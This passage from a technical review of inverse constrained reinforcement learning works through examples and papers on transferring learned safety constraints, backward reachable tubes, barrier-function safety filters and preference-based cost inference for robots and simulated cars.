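The correction fails if these shifts together favour the forbidden action by more than its original disadvantage. In the grid, that disadvantage was 0.501. Going up gained 4.9 in value and going right gained 1.645, so the shift in favour of going up was 3.255. Yue and colleagues list 3.701 in their check of the theorem. That figure doesn't follow from their own action values, but it is also far above 0.501. Changing only the reward would have shifted the comparison by 2.499, and changing only the dynamics by about 0.43. The combined shift is larger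 than the sum of the two because unreliable moves lower the safe route's value by more when the reward they delay is larger.

The theorem is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Its conditions only rearrange the statement that the forbidden action has the highest value in the target. To check them in advance, an engineer would need to know which actions are forbidden there and how a safe expert would behave. An engineer who knew both would have little need for the correction.

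A hard constraint avoids these shifts because only the sign of the cost matters. With a soft constraint, changes in the transition law and the expert's policy matter again, though the new reward still doesn't enter the cost directly.

### What a transferred prohibition guarantees

On a poster about their paper, Yue and colleagues give reward correction a cross and ICRL a tick for safety under hard constraints. The tick is based on their Lemma 5.2. Let G be the set of state-action pairs that bring more reward than the expert's action in both the source and the target. Since experts in both environments avoid these pairs, the pairs must be forbidden in both. By the lemma, a cost inferred by ICRL can prevent an agent in the target from using any pair in G.

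In the proof, the inferred cost of a pair in G must be positive, so any policy that uses the pair breaks a constraint with a threshold of zero. However, Yue and colleagues' 2024 conditions for a feasible cost require only that a tempting action have a higher total cost, including later costs, than the expert's. The cost could be on the action itself or on the cell it leads to. For hard constraints, the text after the explicit formula sets the expected future cost V to zero, which places the cost on the action and makes the proof work. But in the grid example and the larger gridworlds, Yue and colleagues show the learned constraint as a property of cells.

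If the cost is on cells, the lemma can fail. Suppose a second forbidden cell, y, lies to the left of (0,3). In the source, the robot can enter y only from (0,3) and can leave only by returning there. A robot at (0,3) is one step from the goal, so it has no reason to enter y, and y gets no inferred cost. Someone then rebuilds the floor, and the only change is that going up from (0,1) leads to y instead of (0,2).

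Going up still gets the robot to the goal on its third move, so it is worth 4.9, compared with 2.401 for going right. It is forbidden and tempting in both environments, so it belongs to G. But the only inferred cost is on (0,2), which the robot no longer enters, so an agent that obeys the inferred constraint goes up and lands on y.

Putting the cost on the action solves this problem, since "up from (0,1)" remains forbidden wherever it leads, but it creates another, which is already present in Yue and colleagues' original grid. An agent at (1,2) can go up and around, or left through the forbidden cell. Both ways reach the goal on the third move, so going left earns no extra reward and the formal conditions give it no cost. The only forbidden action is going up from (0,1), so even in the source, an agent could go right, then up, then left onto the forbidden cell without losing any reward.

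With the target's unreliable moves and the reward still at 10, the agent is no longer indifferent. At (1,2), going up is worth 4.55, because (1,3) is now slippery, and going left is worth 4.9, so the agent goes left into the forbidden cell. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because going left from (1,2) wasn't tempting in the source and so isn't in G. But the change in dynamics alone is enough to make a prohibition on actions fail, while a penalty of 3 on the cell would have kept the agent out. Whether the learned function applies to cells or to actions can matter more than whether it is a penalty or a prohibition.

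### Covering what the agent can reach

Yue and colleagues assume that the source and target are similar, but this assumption only requires G to contain at least one pair. It doesn't limit how many dangers lie outside G. A guarantee that covers the whole target requires the inferred forbidden set to include every truly forbidden pair that the agent can reach there.

To make this exact, let F be the set of pairs that the true rule forbids in the target, and F̂ the set that the inferred constraint forbids. Some of the remaining pairs may lead, with some probability, to a state where F̂ permits nothing. An agent that has to obey F̂ with certainty can't use them, so add them to F̂ and repeat until there are no more to add. Call the enlarged set F̂⁺, and let R be the set of states that the agent can reach from its starting states, under the new law, using only pairs outside F̂⁺. If the agent has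 a permitted action in every starting state, the inferred constraint is sufficient exactly when

every pair (s,a) in F with s in R is also in F̂⁺

If this holds, an agent that obeys the inferred constraint visits only states in R, where none of its permitted actions are truly forbidden. If it doesn't hold, some truly forbidden state-action pair is reachable and permitted. An agent that chooses at random among its permitted actions will then break the true constraint with positive probability, even though it obeys the inferred one.

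The condition is weaker than requiring F̂ to contain all of F, because F̂ doesn't have to cover dangers that the agent can't reach. Containing all of F guarantees safety under any transition law, but this condition applies to only one law at a time, since R depends on the law.

F can also depend on the transition law. If the true rule is "never enter this cell", then F consists of every pair that has some chance of leading into the cell. A new law changes those pairs, so a list of forbidden actions goes out of date, while a list of forbidden cells stays correct. The reverse is true if the rule is about an action, such as never pressing a particular switch. Forbidding both the cell (0,2) and the move up from (0,1) would have prevented both failures above, but it would also have banned a harmless move if moving up had led somewhere safe on the rebuilt floor.

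Nobody can check the condition completely without knowing the true rule, but an engineer with a model of the target can find the pairs where it might fail. The engineer lists the pairs that the agent could reach under the inferred constraint, then removes those that the expert used in the source. The constraint permits every remaining pair, though no demonstration shows it to be safe. In the grid with unreliable moves, "left from (1,2)" would be on this list, and it would stand out because the agent now prefers it.

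### Experiments that change the reward as well

Yue and colleagues' main experiments use four 7×7 grids. The agent has eight moves, including diagonals, and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it enters a forbidden cell. In the source environments, a move is random with probability 0.05 and the goal reward is 1. In the target environments, the probability is 0.1 and the goal rewards are 2, 7, 7 and 15.

In all four sources, the reward correction led to a good policy sooner than ICRL did. In all four targets, the agent with the transferred correction entered forbidden cells. With the transferred cost function, the agent's costs converged to zero and it earned about as much as the expert. The curves average three training runs.

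These results support the claim that a penalty is fragile when the reward grows, but they provide very little evidence about new dynamics. The goal reward rises by a factor of 2 to 15, while the chance of slipping in any particular direction rises from 0.6 to 1.25 per cent. In the small grid, doubling the reward made the penalty fail without any change in the dynamics, and the larger reward probably had a similar effect here. A further test on the first of the four grids, with a small cost budget instead of a hard constraint, changed only the reward. The correction remained safe up to a reward of 1.4 and failed from 1.6 upwards. That threshold is below the reward of 2 in the main experiment, although the two tests used different limits.

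The success of the transferred cost function is also less informative than it looks. A larger goal reward can't make a correct prohibition wrong, and slightly more frequent slips are unlikely to open a new route through cells the expert had no reason to enter. Random moves can also carry an agent into any neighbouring cell, so an agent that ever stands next to a forbidden cell has a small expected cost rather than zero.

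For a continuous environment, Yue and colleagues used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for the distance it covers. The forbidden region is everything at or beyond x = −3. The target environment multiplies the reward by 1.1 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the robot's observations. The results again come from three runs. The correction learned faster in the source but failed to prevent violations in the target, where the cost function did better.

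Neither change affects the transition law. The robot's body and the ground are the same, and a given command in a given state still has the same result. Multiplying the reward by 1.1 is equivalent to shrinking the penalty by 9 per cent. The small grid's penalty would still have worked, since its limit was a 20 per cent rise in the reward. Either the half-cheetah's penalty was closer to the minimum, or the noise contributed to the failure by making the robot misjudge its position.

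None of these experiments keeps the reward fixed while the dynamics change. A run of the four grids with a goal reward of 1 and a random-move probability of 0.1 would have been easy to add. Yue and colleagues do give one worked example in which only the transition law differs. It has a soft constraint, and the cost inferred by ICRL permits a violation.

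## A car avoiding an obstacle: constraints that include the car's own limits

The forbidden cell in the grid was the same for every robot. Momentum complicates this, because a moving machine can reach a point where it can no longer avoid breaking a rule, even though it hasn't broken it yet. Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at 10 metres per second and can't steer away. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop, so once it is closer than that it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. If it can only brake at 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres.

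| Speed | Strong brakes (5 m/s²) | Weak brakes (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 6.25 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 100 m |

The car's state is its distance from the wall and its speed. The failure set contains the states in which the car has broken the rule by touching the wall. The backward reachable tube (BRT) contains the failure set and every state from which the car can no longer avoid it. New brakes change the BRT but not the failure set.

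Drivers of both cars follow the same rule of keeping off the wall. But a careful driver with weak brakes is never 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, while one with strong brakes may often be. A program that forbids whatever the driver never does would therefore infer a different rule from each. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri and colleagues prove that constraint learning does this when the demonstrations cover enough, recovering the expert's backward reachable tube (the states from which the expert can't avoid failure) instead of the failure set.

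### Two rules that allow the same driving

The proof starts with the lemma that an agent maximising its reward while avoiding the failure set has the same best policies as one maximising it while avoiding the BRT. The BRT contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the BRT also avoids the failure set. A policy that enters the BRT goes on to enter the failure set, so a policy that never fails must also avoid the BRT. The two constraints therefore allow the same policies, whatever the reward is.

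Demonstrations on one car are therefore not enough to distinguish these rules from each other or from any rule in between. If the driver with strong brakes were also told never to do 10 m/s within 5 metres of the wall, they would drive the same way, because a car in that state is about to crash anyway. Knowing how good the brakes are doesn't help either, since every forbidden set between the failure set and the BRT has the same BRT. The theorem describes which of these equally good explanations a particular kind of program returns.

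The lemma requires a hard constraint. If the rule allowed a crash on one trip in a hundred, the driver could also enter the BRT on one trip in a hundred. If the car's motion is partly random, the BRT must include every state from which the driver can't rule out a crash, because the allowed probability of a crash is zero.

### What the classifier marks

The expert in the theorem maximises reward plus causal entropy under a hard constraint, so its behaviour is noisy but always safe. The program first trains an agent with the same reward and entropy bonus but no constraint. The entropy bonus leads this agent to try every action, so it visits every state at least occasionally, including states where it has hit the wall.

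The program then trains a classifier c(s) to give higher values to the agent's states than to the expert's. It maximises the average of

log σ(c(s⁺) − c(s⁻))

where s⁺ is a state from the agent's runs, s⁻ is one from the expert's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Apart from an arbitrary constant, the best possible classifier is

c(s) = log [ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

where ρ is the frequency with which each of them visits the state.

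Suppose the unconstrained car spends 1 per cent of its time about 20 metres from the wall at about 10 m/s. If the driver with strong brakes spends 0.5 per cent of the time there, c is log 2, or about 0.7. The driver with weak brakes is never there, so the ratio's denominator is zero and c is infinite. The program forbids the states where c is infinite. By the lemma, the expert never enters the BRT, and if entropy leads it to visit every other state, the forbidden states are exactly the BRT after a single round of training.

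This argument relies on a perfect solver, with exact visiting frequencies and a classifier that can output infinity. A real network can't output infinity, so the user has to choose a cut-off, and a state the expert rarely visits may then look like one it never visits. As a result, the learned margin can depend on the expert's driving habits as well as the car's braking ability.

It also relies on the expert visiting every state outside the BRT, which entropy alone can't ensure. For example, a yard might be surrounded by a ring of soft ground that the car mustn't touch. The yard is safe, but the expert can't reach it without crossing the ring. The unconstrained agent drives straight across, so c is infinite in the yard as well as on the ring, and the program forbids both. A new robot that starts in the yard would then have no permitted policy. The program therefore recovers the BRT plus any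 safe places that the expert can't safely reach.

In the earlier sections on tempting actions, the expert's absence from a place was informative only if going there would have brought more reward. Here the expert tries everything safe, so every absence is informative, which is why the theorem can recover a whole set from one round of comparison. Few human drivers try everything safe, and recordings of a driver who always brakes early would produce too wide a margin even for a car with excellent brakes.

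### Two simulated cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on two versions of a simulated vehicle similar to a Dubins car, a standard model of a car that moves in the direction it faces. Its state is its position and heading. One control adds to or subtracts from a cruising speed of 0.6, and the other sets the rate of turning. Both controls range from −1.5 to 1.5 in the agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in the less agile one. A disturbance can push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis. The car has to reach a goal without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1 in the middle.

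They trained an expert for each car, giving it the obstacle's location, and recorded about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. From these, they used the multi-task method described earlier to infer a constraint for each car, using a neural network with outputs between −1 and 1. They counted states with an output above 0.6 as unsafe. A reachability solver computed the ground-truth BRT from the dynamics and the true obstacle, on a grid with 200 points for each of the three variables, or 8 million in all.

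The solver's BRT was larger for the less agile car, and the learned sets resembled the two BRTs when plotted. Qadri and colleagues also report accuracy, precision (the share of marked states that are unsafe), recall (the share of unsafe states that the program marked) and F1, which combines precision and recall. They average these scores over three runs and attribute the errors to limited coverage. More tasks would have helped, but each one requires training a full policy inside the learning loop.

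The scores are harder to interpret than the plots. The chart's caption describes them as a comparison with the "true failure set", while the text uses them as evidence that the program recovered the BRT. If the caption is right, a perfect score for the less agile car would count against the theorem, because its BRT is supposed to be larger than the obstacle. Scoring each learned set against the obstacle and both BRTs would have made the test much clearer.

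The cars' speeds also show that the BRTs differ because of the disturbance. With the controls added to the cruising speed, the agile car can move at any speed from −0.9 to 2.1 and the less agile one at any speed from −0.1 to 1.3, so both can stop. Without the disturbance, neither could be forced into the obstacle, and both BRTs would be the same as the failure set.

The disturbance pushes hardest, at about 0.85, when it is at its maximum on both axes. An agile car facing the obstacle can reverse at 0.9, just fast enough to counter this push. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn round and drive away. A half-turn takes it 4.5 seconds, compared with 2.1 for the agile car.

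So the size of the expert's margin depends on how the disturbance behaves. The solver assumes the worst possible push at every moment. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so an expert trained against them could drive into parts of the calculated BRT and nearly always get out again. The learned set would then be smaller than the solver's, even with unlimited data.

Qadri and colleagues think earlier researchers missed the difference between the BRT and the failure set because they often used agile robots, for which the two are nearly the same.

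### Moving the constraint from one car to the other

Any BRT contains the failure set it comes from, so an exactly recovered BRT is a sufficient constraint whatever brakes the new car has, as long as the true rule is still the same. (If the program leaves part of the failure set unmarked, the unsafe transfers from the previous section are possible again.)

The constraint can restrict the target car more than safety requires, depending on which car provided the demonstrations. It forbids nothing that the target could safely do if the source's BRT lies inside the target's, but any part of the source's BRT that lies outside contains states from which the target could have stayed safe, and the constraint forbids those too.

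A constraint inferred from a car with weak brakes can be needlessly restrictive for a car with strong brakes. Suppose the car with strong brakes is 25 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and has to stop just in front of it. Without the constraint, it could drive 15 metres without slowing and then brake hard, which takes 3.5 seconds in total. With the constraint, it has to brake gently from the start, which takes 5 seconds. If it starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, it can easily stop, but it is already inside the forbidden set, so no policy satisfies the constraint. Between two obstacles, the less agile car's margins may even overlap and close a gap that the agile car could drive through.

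In the other direction, where the constraint is transferred to a less agile car, Qadri and colleagues consider two cases. If the source car is so agile that its BRT equals the failure set, the lemma applies directly and the constraint is not over-restrictive. If the source car is only moderately agile, they argue that the constraint becomes over-restrictive, because the less agile car must avoid both the learned set and every state from which it would be forced into that set. They point out that this enlarged set contains the less agile car's own BRT, and conclude that the car will avoid states from which it could have remained safe.

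That conclusion seems to be wrong, because under their own assumptions the two sets are equal. They assume that the BRTs are nested, with the moderately agile car's inside the less agile car's. From any state where the less agile car can stay safe, it has some way of driving that never leads to failure. By the lemma, driving this way also keeps the car out of its own BRT, and so out of the smaller BRT inside it. The learned constraint therefore permits everything that the less agile car can safely do.

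The braking example confirms this. The constraint learned from the car with strong brakes forbids being within 10 metres of the wall at 10 m/s. Suppose the car with weak brakes has to obey this constraint and is travelling at 10 m/s. If it brakes as hard as it can from 30 metres, it stops with 5 metres to spare and never comes close to the forbidden set. If it waits until 24 metres, it violates the constraint 0.67 metres from the wall, while still moving at 2.6 m/s, and then hits the wall at 2 m/s. At 10 m/s, the car can satisfy the learned constraint if it is more than 25 metres away, but not if it is closer. The same is true when the constraint is its own BRT.

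Nesting holds when the more agile machine can make every movement the other can, but real machines often have different strengths. Suppose the obstacle is a post, and one car can brake at 5 m/s² but can't steer, while another has no brakes but can swerve round the post in 0.7 seconds. At 10 m/s, the first car needs 10 metres to avoid the post and the second needs 7. At 3 m/s, the first needs 0.9 metres and the second needs 2.1. Neither BRT contains the other, so each car's constraint would keep the other safe but rule out some states it could handle.

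This argument is about sets, and Qadri and colleagues report no policies trained under another car's constraint. An experiment would be informative because a learned constraint is never the exact BRT, and an agent in training may not find the safe policies that exist in theory. The lemma guarantees that the car with weak brakes can obey the strong car's rule from 30 metres. But the rule doesn't mark 25 metres as dangerous, so the car has to learn from its own crashes, or from a model of its brakes, to slow down there.

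### Learning a value instead of a reward

As mentioned earlier, Qadri and colleagues liken a BRT to a value function rather than to a reward. A reward applies to the current state, whereas a value function adds up what will follow from it. The safety version of a value function gives the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best to stay away. For the braking car, this is

B(d, v) = d − v²/2a

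where d is the distance to the wall. A negative value means that the car can't stop in time, so the BRT consists of the states where B is zero or less. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, B is 5 with strong brakes and −10 with weak ones. The distance itself is 15 metres for both.

A value function makes decisions easier because the planning is already done. Similarly, an agent with the BRT for its own car can abandon a run well before an unavoidable crash. Qadri and colleagues expect this to reduce the number of samples needed to train a safe policy, though they didn't test it. The value function is also harder to reuse, because the planning used the old value of a. A BRT differs from a value function in one way, however. A value function from the wrong environment can favour a harmful action, whereas a BRT from the wrong car can only be too cautious, provided the program recovered it correctly.

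Qadri and colleagues suggest using dynamics-free features, as arguments for reward transfer do, provided that the target system can match the expert's behaviour on those features. In the braking example, the program could use only distance and ignore speed. A driver who covers every safe state will sometimes approach the wall at walking pace, so the recordings include every distance above zero. The classifier would then mark only the wall, whichever car the driver used. Anwar and colleagues did something similar when they retrained the Ant's constraint on its x and y coordinates alone, which would have removed a stopping margin if there had been one. But leaving out speed works only if the true rule doesn't involve it. If the driver was also obeying a speed limit of 3 m/s near the wall, a program that uses only distance would miss that limit.

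### When the margin is useful: safety filters

For some purposes, the BRT is what an engineer wants. A safety filter is a program that watches an ordinary controller and overrides it when necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary. If B is the function and Ḃ is its rate of change, the filter picks the control closest to the one requested that satisfies

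Ḃ + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so the system never crosses the boundary.

The safety value above works as a barrier function for the braking car. With strong brakes and α(B) = B, the inequality requires braking of at least 5(1 − B/v). At 10 m/s, the filter does nothing until the car is 20 metres from the wall. If the car is still travelling at 10 m/s, the filter requires braking of 2.5 m/s² at 15 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 10 metres.

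To train a neural network as a barrier function, engineers need examples of safe and unsafe states. Labels based on the failure set would be wrong, because they would mark a car 1 metre from the wall at 10 m/s as safe when it can no longer avoid a crash. The states outside the BRT form the largest region in which some controller can keep the car indefinitely, and a filter has to stop the car from leaving it.

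Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, get these labels from an inferred constraint. Their method uses the system's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the goal without regard for safety. It compares the states that the filtered controller visits with those in the expert's demonstrations, updates the constraint, and uses it to label simulated states for training the barrier function. They tested the method on four simulated systems and compared the resulting barrier functions with ones trained on the true labels.

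| System | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot that can stop anywhere | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Dubins car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

On the first three systems, inferred labels worked nearly as well as true ones. Yang and Sibai describe the performance as comparable overall, but the quadrotor crashed more than ten times as often with inferred labels. Some of that difference comes from a shortcut they used to save training time. Without it, the collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent. Two earlier methods that also learn barrier functions from demonstrations did far worse on the quadrotor, with collision rates of 66 and 75 per cent.

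The point robot can stop anywhere, so its BRT is just the obstacle, which the program found correctly. But the program also marked areas far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations didn't go there. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that it also over-restricts when the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, because it treats the states the expert avoids as forbidden.

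Each filter was tested on the system that had provided its demonstrations. Moving a filter to a different system reverses the risk described above. Suppose the strong car's filter is installed in the car with weak brakes. At 10 m/s, the filter does not intervene until the car is 20 metres from the wall, but this car needs 25 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Training a new policy under the strong car's constraint would have been safe without reducing performance, because training takes the whole trip into account. The filter responds only to the current state, and its braking point is based on the strong car's brakes. Moving the filter from the weak car to the strong one is safe but makes the car brake earlier than it needs to.

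An engineer who knows the new car's dynamics can avoid this by treating the learned set as the failure set, calculating its BRT for the new car, and building the filter from that. With the weak brakes, this replaces the strong car's 10 metres with the correct 25. The calculation is easy for a car with two or three state variables. For a quadrotor with six, using the 200 grid points per variable that Qadri and colleagues used would require 64 trillion points, so the engineer would have to approximate the new BRT with a neural network as well.

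## A limited cost budget: how an inferred cost can permit violations

A hard constraint can leave an unreliable robot with no way to reach its goal, as it did in the grid with slippery cells. A soft constraint avoids this by limiting only the average cost, but then the inferred cost must have the right size as well as the right sign. If the inferred cost is too small, a forbidden route can fit within the budget under a new transition law.

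### A shortcut that becomes cheap enough

Yue and colleagues show this in the grid with two columns and five rows. The cell (0,2) now has a true cost of 1 instead of being banned. The robot reaches it two steps after the start, so with γ = 0.7 the shortcut has a discounted cost of 0.7² = 0.49. The budget is 0.8 × 0.7², or 0.392. (Yue and colleagues print the exponent as −2, but this doesn't change the comparison because the same factor multiplies the costs and the budget.) The totals below leave out the factor of 0.7².

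In the source, the shortcut costs 1 and the limit is 0.8, so the expert takes the detour, which costs 0. If a program infers a cost of 0.85 for the shortcut cell, that cost is equally consistent with the detour, because it is also over the limit. In the target, the move up from (0,1) enters the cell only 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise the robot slides right to (1,1) and can continue up the safe column.

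| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| True cost of the shortcut | 1 | 0.9 |
| Inferred cost of the shortcut | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The inferred cost now permits the shortcut, although the shortcut's true cost is an eighth over the budget. The reward, the true cost and the budget are unchanged.

Under the true cost, the robot may take the shortcut only if the move succeeds at most 80 per cent of the time. Under the inferred cost, that threshold rises to 0.8/0.85, or about 94 per cent. At success rates between these two values, the robot breaks the limit.

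The example works only if neither the expert nor the robot randomises. An expert who could randomise would take the shortcut on 80 per cent of trips, which uses the whole budget and earns more than the detour. This follows from a lemma by Yue and colleagues (2024) that an expert who passes up a more rewarding action must have no budget left. The expert in the grid has used none of its budget. A robot that could randomise would break the limit even in the source, because an inferred cost of 0.85 lets it take the shortcut on 94 per cent of trips. Randomising affects the average cost in the same way as a slippery floor.

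In the earlier example of the lobby and the ramp, the operator was exactly at the limit, so this problem didn't arise. Choosing the wrong one of two equally good explanations still led to a violation on the new wheels.

### A guarantee for every transition law

One condition limits the damage whatever the new dynamics are. Let c be the true cost and ĉ the inferred one, and suppose that for some number α > 0,

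ĉ(s,a) ≥ α c(s,a) for every state-action pair

For a given policy and transition law, let m(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. This is the occupancy measure divided by 1 − γ. Since m is never negative,

inferred total = Σ m(s,a) ĉ(s,a) ≥ α Σ m(s,a) c(s,a) = α × true total

A policy whose inferred total is at most ε therefore has a true total of at most ε/α. A new transition law changes m, but both sums use the same m, so the bound holds under every law.

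In the grid, α is 0.85, so the bound is 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. The true cost in the target is 0.9, which is within the bound. If the move succeeded about 94 per cent of the time, the true cost would reach the bound, so no tighter bound is possible for this α.

An engineer who knows α can restore the true limit by lowering the threshold for the inferred cost to αε. In the grid, αε is 0.68, and the robot may take the shortcut only if the move succeeds at most 80 per cent of the time, the same condition as under the true cost. With several costly cells, α is the lowest ratio among them, so the lower threshold is stricter than necessary for the other cells.

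The condition also covers hard constraints, where ε is zero. In that case ε/α is zero for any positive α, so the inferred cost only has to be positive wherever the true cost is. In the lobby and ramp example, the program inferred a cost of 0 for the ramp when the true cost was 2. No positive α satisfies the condition there, so the condition gives no guarantee.

### Why the detour doesn't reveal α

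The expert's detour shows only that the shortcut's true cost is above 0.8, so it could be 0.81 or 100. If it is 100, α is 0.0085. In the target, the inferred total is still 0.765, so the robot takes the shortcut, at an average true cost of 90.

More recordings of the detour would only give the same inequality. A task with a larger reward for the shortcut wouldn't help either, because an expert who never randomises would still have to refuse the shortcut.

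To establish α, the program needs an upper bound on the true cost of every pair. Demonstrations can supply this bound only for pairs the expert visits. If costs are non-negative and an expert within the budget visits a pair m times on average, with discounting, that pair can cost at most ε/m. For example, an expert who took the shortcut on 80 per cent of trips would show that the cell costs at most 1. But the conditions that Yue and colleagues use for soft constraints exclude experts who randomise, and demonstrations give no upper bound for a cell that every expert avoids.

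The bound can come from outside the demonstrations. If the engineer knows that no visit to a cell can cost more than 1, an inferred cost of 1 for each avoided cell is high enough. This choice is safe, but it may overstate the true cost of many cells.

### When only the reward changes

In the earlier test on the first of their 7×7 grids, Yue and colleagues changed only the goal reward. The true costs were 1 and the budget was 0.015. The reward correction failed there, but the inferred cost stayed safe at every reward they tried.

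| Goal reward in the target | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Inferred cost | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The budget is so small that this is nearly a hard constraint. With γ = 0.7, a visit to a forbidden cell that is certain to happen exceeds the budget if it comes before the twelfth step. If it comes within the first six steps, an inferred cost of just 0.13 is enough to exceed the budget, so the test could hardly detect a cost that was several times too small. The program may also have inferred costs that were too large. In the main experiment on the same grid, where the true cost is also 1, the colour scale for the inferred costs goes up to about 15.

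Yue and colleagues explain why the inferred cost does better by applying their earlier formula for shifts in value to an action's expected total cost. The term for the change in reward drops out, leaving one term for the transition law and one for the expert's policy. In the 0.85 example, the change in the transition law accounts for the whole drop from 0.85 to 0.765.

Yue and colleagues also say that an inferred cost fails when a forbidden action has a lower cost than the action a safe expert would take in the target. In their own example, the inferred cost fails even though this condition is not met. The shortcut still has a cost of 0.765 and the expert's detour still has a cost of 0, but 0.765 is now below the budget.

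A corollary restores safety if the transition law is unchanged and the source's optimal policies are still optimal in the target. If an action brings more reward than the expert's in both environments, the 2024 lemma implies that the expert is already at the limit, and the conditions on feasible costs imply that the action costs more than the expert's. Replacing the expert's action with this one, even occasionally, therefore exceeds the budget. The corollary doesn't cover new dynamics, because it assumes an unchanged transition law, which makes both terms in the formula for the shift zero.

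Even for a new reward, the proof has a gap because it considers only policies that swap the expert's action for the tempting one, while an agent can also save budget elsewhere. In the building with the disturbance budget, the corridor, lobby and storeroom cost 3, 1 and 0, and the limit is 1. Suppose the program infers a cost of 2 for the corridor and gets the others right. The lobby is still the best choice in the source, so the inferred cost is consistent with the operator's choice.

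Now suppose the corridor route becomes worth 18 points instead of 10. Under the true costs, the lobby's 8 points are still the best the robot can do, so both assumptions hold. But under the inferred costs, the robot can use the corridor on half its trips and the storeroom on the other half, for an average of 10 points. The true cost of doing this is 1.5, which equals the bound because α is 2/3. A new reward can therefore expose a soft cost that was already too small, even though the reward doesn't appear in the formula for the shift.

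### Rankings leave the same gap

People can also teach a program about costs by comparing recorded trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn both the cost and the threshold this way. Annotators choose the safer of two trajectories and label each one safe or unsafe. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one trajectory rises as its estimated cost falls relative to the other's.

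A model can rank and label every trip correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose the limit on the average is 20, nine trips in ten cost 10, and the tenth costs 200. The average is 29, which breaks the limit. If the model gives the tenth trip a cost of 40, the order and the labels stay the same, but the average is 13, which is within the limit. Li and colleagues argue that such errors are common because one accident often leads to others, so a few trips have very high costs. An "unsafe" label, like the expert's detour, shows that the cost is above the limit but not by how much.

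Their remedy is a dead zone, which requires the program to push the estimated cost of unsafe trajectories above a margin δ, not just above the limit. They compared this with the standard model and with an agent given the true cost. The average true costs on three navigation tasks are below, with returns in brackets.

| Task | Limit | Standard model | With dead zone | True cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
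| Goal | 20 | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) | 20.7 (23.5) |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) | 36.2 (4.8) |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 38.3 (9.0) |

The standard model exceeded the cost limit by 20 to 35 per cent. The dead zone corrected this with little loss of return in the Goal and Button tasks, but in the Push task the agent's return was a third lower than that of the agent that knew the true cost. The method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* was far more cautious. In the Button task it kept the cost to 4.3, a tenth of the limit, and its return was negative.

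The choice of dead-zone width, δ, matters. A δ of 0.1 barely helped, 1 worked best, and 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues adjust δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe trips matches the share in newly labelled ones. Without these new labels, the cost in the Goal task was 22.7, over the limit. They didn't change the transition law, but the same adjustment could use labels from a target environment, though someone would first have to let a possibly unsafe agent run there.

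### How much margin to keep

One cautious option is to give the robot no more budget than the expert used. The single-task algorithm in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* does this by setting the budget to the expert's total under the inferred cost. In the grid, that total is zero, so the robot must avoid the cell completely, regardless of the size of the cell's cost.

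This gives up reward whenever the true budget would have allowed the shortcut. Suppose the move up succeeds 75 per cent of the time, so the shortcut's true cost is 0.75. With a goal reward of 10, going up from (0,1) returns 4.28 and the detour returns 2.40. The cautious robot takes the detour and loses 44 per cent of its return without gaining any safety.

Another option is to keep the threshold and make the inferred costs as large as the demonstrations allow. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) does this in the theoretical version of its method, which repeatedly raises the cost of the lowest-cost policy the agent has found so far while keeping the expert's cost within the budget. In the grid, this would push the cost of (0,2) well past 0.85. According to the paper, though, the procedure eventually rules out everything except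 the expert's own trajectories, which would leave very little to transfer. The practical algorithm instead uses a weighted mixture of the agent's policies and has no proof of convergence.

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user set the margin by choosing a confidence level. Their program estimates a range for how acceptable each trajectory is, for example the share of people who would call it safe, and uses a low value from that range instead of the average. At 90 per cent confidence, it uses the value that the true share has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding. If nine comparable cases were all safe, and every share was equally likely beforehand, that value is 0.79. With 99 such cases, it is 0.98. The constraint therefore starts strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate. If the resulting policy earns too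 little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

That is a sensible way to handle a shortage of data, but not knowing the size of a cost is a different problem. A thousand recorded detours in the source give no more evidence than one about whether the cell costs 0.81 or 100. If the margin shrinks as detours accumulate, the robot may lose protection it needs under new dynamics.

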